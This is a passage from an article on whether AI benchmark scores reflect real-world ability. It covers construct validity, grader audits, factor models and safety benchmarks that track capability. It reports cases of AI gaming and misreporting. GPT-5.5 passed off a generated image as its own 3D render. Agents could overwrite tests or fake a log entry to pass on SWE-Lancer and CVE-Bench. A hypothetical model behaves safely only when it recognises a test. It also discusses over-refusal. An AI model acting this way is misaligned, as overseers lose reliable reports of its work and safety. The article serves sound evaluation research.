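| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus | 80.3% (version 4.7) | 8.3% (version 4.8) |

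The GDPval scores come from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). The Remote Labor Index scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on that index, at 15.8%.

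The success criteria differ, although they look alike. A GDPval expert usually compares a few office documents and can prefer the AI's version despite some faults. A freelance project may have many parts, and the evaluators judge whether a client would accept the whole delivery. One project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations. If an AI had an 85% chance of doing each of the six parts acceptably, and the parts were independent, it would satisfy the client only 38% of the time.

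That still leaves a large drop to 6%, most of which probably comes from the type of work. Language models are good at text and at files they can produce with code, but much weaker at operating graphical software. Project length seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects took people longer, although it did on METR's software tasks.

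Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model everything it needs at the start and allow no questions or revisions. They compare the two benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers only a small part of a job. The Remote Labor Index has a high share of multimedia projects because its makers chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening. Readers can therefore infer little from its low scores about how well models do accounting, or from GDPval's high scores about how well they do animation.

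The gap between models on GDPval also depends on how ties are counted. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by 10 points if only wins count, but by 3 points if ties count too. The gap also varies by file type. The Decoder reports that in GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by 9 points on Excel files but by only one point on a mixed group of other formats. The Decoder suspects that attractive layouts sway the experts, though OpenAI gave no explanation.

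On the Remote Labor Index, replacing the human graders with an automated judge would have changed the scores far more. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge from an AI agent and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a render of its own malformed 3D model. To notice this, a grader had to open the 3D file, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it shrank the gap between these two from 2 percentage points to about 1.

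Fable 5 completed 38 projects successfully and Opus 4.8 completed 20. The difference is unlikely to be chance, although Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year, but this longer trend is harder to interpret because the newest models also had better software, up to 24 hours per project instead of the one hour allowed in the first round, and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved.

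Clients may also get a lot of use from a model that can't complete a whole project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and a shift in demand could have many causes.

### From FrontierMath to open problems

The clearest case of a benchmark gain that carried over is in mathematics. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest are in Tier 4. In April, OpenAI reported 35.4% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.5 and 39.6% for the Pro version. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for Astra on a second version of the test. The two versions may not be equally hard, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 83.0% on the second version.

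Over the same months, AI began to settle open mathematical problems. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

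This is strong evidence that the rising scores reflected real mathematical ability, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. It doesn't show that the scores measured how much of mathematics AI could do. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the unreleased model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them. At the time, the best public model had nearly full marks on Tier 4. FrontierMath's problems have answers that their authors already knew, while an open problem may need an idea that nobody has had.

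A 9% success rate is extraordinary here, though it would be useless in a tool for processing invoices. In the earlier formula, T was very large because no one had solved these problems by hand, so even a small q made the attempt worthwhile. Checking the results was also much easier than finding them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Such mistakes waste some of mathematicians' time, whereas a wrong answer about a severe headache could lead to a death.

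### Hurricanes

In weather forecasting, the test and the task are almost the same. A forecaster predicts where a storm will be in three days, and three days later anyone can measure how far off the prediction was. Developes use the same measure to test models on past storms, so a model that does well there needs only to do the same with new storms. The answers to a live forecast also can't leak into the training data, because they don't exist yet.

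Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model's forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

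Lowry's comparison covers only part of one season. Forecasts issued a few hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors, so there are fewer independent tests than forecasts. Still, the advantage appeared on storms that formed after the model was developed, and it gives officials about one more day of equally reliable warning than earlier models did.

### Adding a person to the test

The official hurricane forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, but their forecasts of storms' paths were less accurate than the model's. They may have had good reasons to depart from it, such as avoiding abrupt changes that would confuse the public. In medicine, too, experts using AI have done worse than the AI alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model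 alone. In another study they cite, AI didn't make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays, although the AI alone did better than they did.

One model's lead over another when working alone can disappear once a person decides what to ask it and which of its answers to use. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this, because experts sometimes reject correct suggestions and lose the benefit. The loss is smallest where something other than the user's judgement can identify a correct answer, such as a proof checker in mathematics. Software developers have tests, but these miss many faults, and reading the code takes time that the model was supposed to save.

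An evaluator of a conversational tool should therefore measure how the person and model perform together, with users like the intended ones. Someone choosing a model for storm forecasts can rely much more on the model's past accuracy alone, if the test uses the same forecast period and the same kinds of storm. Most office work falls between these cases. A company could use a benchmark to decide which models to try, then choose among them based on its staff's results.

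### What forecasters expected

The developer trial made many people doubt that benchmark gains meant much in practice, but forecasts of AI progress as a whole have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly every group had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

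Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Because FrontierMath is a benchmark, this error can't show whether the gains were useful. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had already reached $100 billion in July.

The economists and machine-learning experts in METR's trial made the opposite mistake, predicting that AI would cut developers' time by almost 40% when AI actually increased it. Forecasters can underestimate future benchmark scores and still overestimate how much a given tool will help a particular group of people, because these are different problems. Revenue is closer to real use than a benchmark score is, because customers spend their own money and can stop. But it measures what customers believe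 they are getting, and the developers in METR's trial mistakenly believed that AI had made them faster.

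## Validating a benchmark step by step

A trial with real users is the most direct way to find out whether a score matters in practice, but benchmark makers can't run one for every new model. They can find many faults sooner and more cheaply by checking the benchmark itself. The order of the checks matters because they can't decide whether an item belongs in the benchmark until they have defined what it measures, and correlations between scores mean little if the grader passes wrong answers.

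### Define the construct and choose the items

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Some tests don't need one. For example, an employer who has applicants arrange blocks only needs the results to predict good work. If a test samples the work itself, its makers mainly need to choose representative tasks, which Cronbach and Meehl call content validity. Construct validity becomes necessary when no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines the ability, as with mathematical reasoning.

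For the arithmetic benchmark, a usable definition might be "solving word problems in plain English that take two to four steps of arithmetic with whole numbers". The makers should also list what this leaves out, such as geometry and proofs. They can then vary the problems by number of steps (two, three or four), size of numbers (small or large), and whether they include an irrelevant fact. That gives 12 combinations, and 40 items for each make a benchmark of 480. The results will show whether model A leads model B only on problems with small numbers.

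Other skills also affect the score. A model may fail the pens question because it can't multiply, so the makers should also ask for 15 × 12 − 23 × 7 as a separate question. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest in *Measuring what Matters* letting models answer with an expression for the grader to calculate. They also recommend labelling how much each problem depends on reading comprehension and how much on logic.

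Most published benchmarks lack some of this validation. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
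| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, and 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from whatever data was easy to get. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that merely argued their design reflected what users want. For 46 papers that two experts reviewed separately, agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.52, so small differences between these percentages aren't meaningful. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

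### Audit the items and the grader

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, built from known faults in 17 popular agent benchmarks. The checklist covers two conditions that a sound benchmark must meet, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it completed the task. The checklist also covers how benchmark makers report results.

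An easy first check is to run a reference solution through the same environment and grader that the agents will use. If it fails, there is a fault in the solution, the environment or the grader. The opposite check is to run an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of these tasks involve impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and on those the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking database unchanged.

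An agent that reads the rules and refuses an impossible task deserves to pass, so this flaw doesn't inflate every agent's score by 38 points. But it can reverse a ranking. Suppose 62 of 100 tasks are possible. Model A completes half of those and leaves the database unchanged on 60% of the impossible ones, for a score of 54%. Model B often gives up, so it completes only 35% of the possible tasks but leaves the database unchanged on 95% of the impossible ones, for a score of 58%. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show that B's lead comes from inactivity. Requiring the agent to explain its refusal would be even better.

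An evaluator should also run an agent that tries to cheat. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent without the password could still overwrite every test with one that always passes. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

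| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can replace the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Grader passes inaction on impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
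| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

The pattern of results can also reveal faults. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if weak agents pass a hard one, it may have a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues used this method on CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. In trial runs, agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often. They were supposed to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could contact the server themselves. Closing that route cut success rates by 10%. In another attack, agents were supposed to make the database pause, but the grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in a log. Agents could pass by writing the command somewhere it never ran, which had inflated performance by 32.5%.

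Experts should then read a random sample of items, along with passing and failing responses, as OpenAI's engineers did for parts of its coding audits. If they find no faults in 100 random items, as many as 3% of all the items could still be faulty, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no faulty items about one time in 20.

The experts should also classify the failures by cause. If most models fail the word problems because they misread a name, the benchmark measures reading more than arithmetic, even if the grader scores every answer correctly.

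### Compare the scores with other benchmarks

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a psychological test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale support anxiety. Negligible correlations with social class and career goals count against ambition.

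In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske developed this reasoning into two requirements. A test must correlate strongly with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). They also recommended measuring each construct by several methods, since two tests may correlate only because they share a format.

Anyone with a table of model scores can check this by computing rank correlations between its columns. Suppose the makers of a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark compare it with three others. The correlations they should expect depend on what their benchmark really measures.

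| Compared with | Mathematical reasoning | General ability | Skill at multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, written answers | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| History, written answers | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| History, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first row can't distinguish mathematical reasoning from general ability, so a high correlation with another mathematics benchmark isn't enough.

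Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks of the same capability agreed well, but often no better than benchmarks of different capabilities. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, for example, were so similar that the two labels seem to describe one ability. A model's lead on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it is better at reasoning specifically.

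Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly or even negatively with each other. That doesn't prove they are bad, since two bias benchmarks may test different behaviours that both count as bias. Cronbach and Meehl had warned that when two tests correlate less than expected, the problem could be in either test or in the idea of the construct they are meant to measure.

Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. When Desai and colleagues compared only model-judged benchmarks against all others, a shared label no longer predicted higher agreement. Averaging ten benchmarks with the same kind of judge would therefore not remove the errors those judges share.

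Two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because the models tested vary widely in ability. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across such a wide range of models. Among leading models whose abilities vary only a third as much, it would fall to about 0.3, because the error in each score stays the same size. The evaluator should repeat the calculation using only models close in ability to those being compared.

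### Estimate the abilities behind the scores

A latent factor model tries to explain a whole table of correlations with a few unobserved abilities, called factors. For model j on benchmark i, with two factors, the equation is:

score_ij = L_i1 × f_1j + L_i2 × f_2j + e_ij

Here the scores are standardised, f_1j and f_2j are the model's abilities, and e_ij is error specific to that benchmark and model. The loadings L_i1 and L_i2 describe how much the benchmark depends on each ability. If a benchmark has loadings of 0.8 on mathematics and 0.3 on reading, a model that is one unit above average at mathematics and half a unit below average at reading should score 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 units above average. When two benchmarks depend on a single shared factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. The software finds loadings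 that fit the observed correlations.

Item response theory applies similar reasoning to individual questions. Its three-parameter version gives the probability that a model of ability θ passes an item:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty is b, the chance of passing by guessing is c, and the discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose two models are half a unit above and half a unit below an item's difficulty, with no guessing. They pass with probabilities of 73% and 27% if a is 2, but 56% and 44% if a is 0.5, so the same difference in ability produces a much smaller gap. A negative a means that stronger models do worse, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key.

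The theory also provides a discriminant test, which checks whether two benchmarks measure different abilities. Desai and colleagues hid some responses from each pair of benchmarks, then predicted them using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Separate abilities improved AUC by only 0.011 for the pair testing reasoning and knowledge, but by 0.062 for the pair testing refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal).

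In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) investigated whether factors found this way are really abilities, using results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor tracked each model's parameter count, so it may have mostly measured size. Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores through an S-shaped curve. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

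According to the thesis, the new model removes the dominant factor, but the results suggest that accounting for size wasn't the reason. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The abilities in the full model also still correlated with size.

Kearns then used the estimated abilities to predict the top fifth of scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and about 70% of it came from a single task. The approach is promising, but this evidence doesn't show that the abilities it finds generalise better.

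The number of factors also depends on the researcher's choices. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one analysis that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. A factor name such as "reasoning" is the researcher's interpretation of the tasks with high loadings, and it needs support from other evidence.

### Combine benchmarks into an index

If most benchmarks rank models similarly, one number can summarise them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. Its Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single underlying ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the basic equation:

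score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The method can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on a hard benchmark, model B scores 50% on an easy one, and a third model scores 50% on the hard one and 88% on the easy one. With α = 1 for both, the third model's results put the benchmarks two units apart in difficulty, so A is two units more capable than B. But if the third model had memorised part of the easy benchmark and scored 95%, A's calculated lead would grow to almost three units. Running many models on both benchmarks reduces this risk.

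The 2025 version of the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the index now accounts for uncertainty with Bayesian modelling. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index gives more weight to more informative benchmarks, and that its values are meaningful only relative to each other.

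The index predicts some other results well. In the 2025 data, it explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. But both the index and the time horizons rise steadily with each generation of models, so some of this agreement would appear even if they measured different abilities.

Someone choosing between two current models may learn more from where each model's scores depart from the index's predictions than from the index itself. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is named after the main pattern that remains once general ability is removed. A company that wants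 a coding agent could use an index built from software benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes this index and several others.

The exact formula has less effect on the overall ranking of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used item response theory to build its own scale from Artificial Analysis' results. The scale's rank correlation with the company's composite index was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the version, though neighbouring models could still swap places.

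### Test whether the scores predict anything

Strictly, predictive validity concerns results measured after the test. Cronbach and Meehl call it concurrent validity when the results are measured at about the same time as the test. A benchmark maker can test either kind by adding outside results, such as the share of each model's patches that maintainers accepted, to the table of scores. To see whether the new benchmark helps, the maker can compare predictions of acceptance made with and without it. If an existing index alone predicts acceptance just as well, the new benchmark adds nothing for that purpose.

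Results from outside the benchmarks are scarce, so *One Capability or Many?* uses the benchmarks to predict each other. It analyzes 96 model configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, cover professional work or tool use. The paper examines whether these four "economic" benchmarks measure something separate from general ability.

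Zhu first tested for a separate economic factor. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation and was closely associated with models' release dates. Even after adjusting for release date, Zhu found no separate economic factor under a rule fixed in advance.

For the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the linear methods that predicted best, but with tree-based methods the simple average did better. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The result supports publishing separate scores, but it isn't evidence that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic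 benchmarks at once would be a sharper test.

Neither test can establish that a high GDPval score leads to better work in an office. Adding more benchmarks to the table wouldn't change this, because it would still contain no measure of office work.

### Check whether a safety score just tracks capability

Poor discriminant validity is a particular problem for safety benchmarks. In 2024, Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. According to Desai and colleagues, it found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. In Desai and colleagues' own newer study, rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other.

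One question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with other bias benchmarks or with reasoning benchmarks. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

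A safety score that correlates with capability can still be useful. A model that reasons better may make fewer harmful assumptions, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a developer claims that its safety training worked. Suppose that, across many models, the typical safety score is 40 plus half the capability score. Model A has a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 82, two points above the typical 80. Model B has a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 76, six points above the typical 70. B's score is stronger evidence of effective safety training, even though A's is higher.

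Some safety benchmarks do measure something separate. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, fitted its own group much better than the reasoning, knowledge or comprehension groups. Models that scored higher at refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on over-refusal benchmarks, so a developer can't improve both scores just by making a model more cautious.

If a model recognises tests, its score can overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use, and these correlations can't reveal that. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the test prompts and always behaves safely on those, but behaves safely on only 80% of the rest. It would score 92% on the test but behave safely only 80% of the time in ordinary use. A model that was better at spotting tests would score higher without being any safer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using prompts that closely resemble real requests and by comparing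 the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

### Publish an audit trail and plan the benchmark's retirement

People who rely on a score usually can't repeat these checks. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. As a remedy, he proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and describe how people reviewed the items, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains.

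The most useful part of the audit trail would be item-by-item verdicts, which OpenAI didn't publish for its audits. A list of faulty items needn't reveal any answers. The trail should also include the scores of the reference solution and of an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, such an agent scores 38%, so a model that scores 45% is only 7 points above it.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, such as the one the coding company Cursor used to announce its Composer 2.5 model. A company that wants to keep its tasks secret could have an independent reviewer inspect them and publish the findings.

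Benchmark makers should also decide in advance when to retire a benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, with older ones more likely to be saturated. Desai and colleagues excluded a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05. That rule suits a study of 53 models, but a benchmark could pass it and still fail to separate the top five. If a benchmark is meant to rank leading models, its retirement rule should depend on the gaps between those models.

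Faults can be a reason to retire a benchmark before its scores reach the maximum, since flawed items may already account for most of the best models' failures. Repairs may be enough when the cause is simple. For instance, storing copies of the websites used in OSWorld would keep later changes to those sites from breaking its tasks. A repaired benchmark needs a new version number and new scores for the older models. A retired benchmark can still be useful for testing small models or checking that a new version of a product hasn't lost an old ability.

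### Cost, small samples and expiry

Validation takes time and money that a small research team may not have. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or five and a half days on a machine with eight of them. But they have published their results for every item, so a team building a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the scores at much lower cost. It is harder to save money on expert review. A team with little money should probably spend it on checking the items and grader, since even running an agent that does nothing, which costs very little, can reveal a fault large enough to reverse a ranking.

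The shortage of models is harder to fix. With ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, which is too wide to distinguish convergent from discriminant validity. With 50 models, the interval is about 0.67 to 0.88. Models are rarely independent, because many are versions of the same base model or learned from similar data. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families of models. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the published models aren't a random sample.

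Finally, evidence of validity can go out of date. A benchmark may measure reasoning in one generation of models and familiarity with its format in the next. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 from after it, and their findings held in both groups. This suggests that general patterns can last, but a particular benchmark may still become invalid once developers start training for it. Its makers should repeat the checks that take little work for each new generation of models, and the full analysis whenever a new training method or a large change in the rankings gives them reason to doubt the old results.
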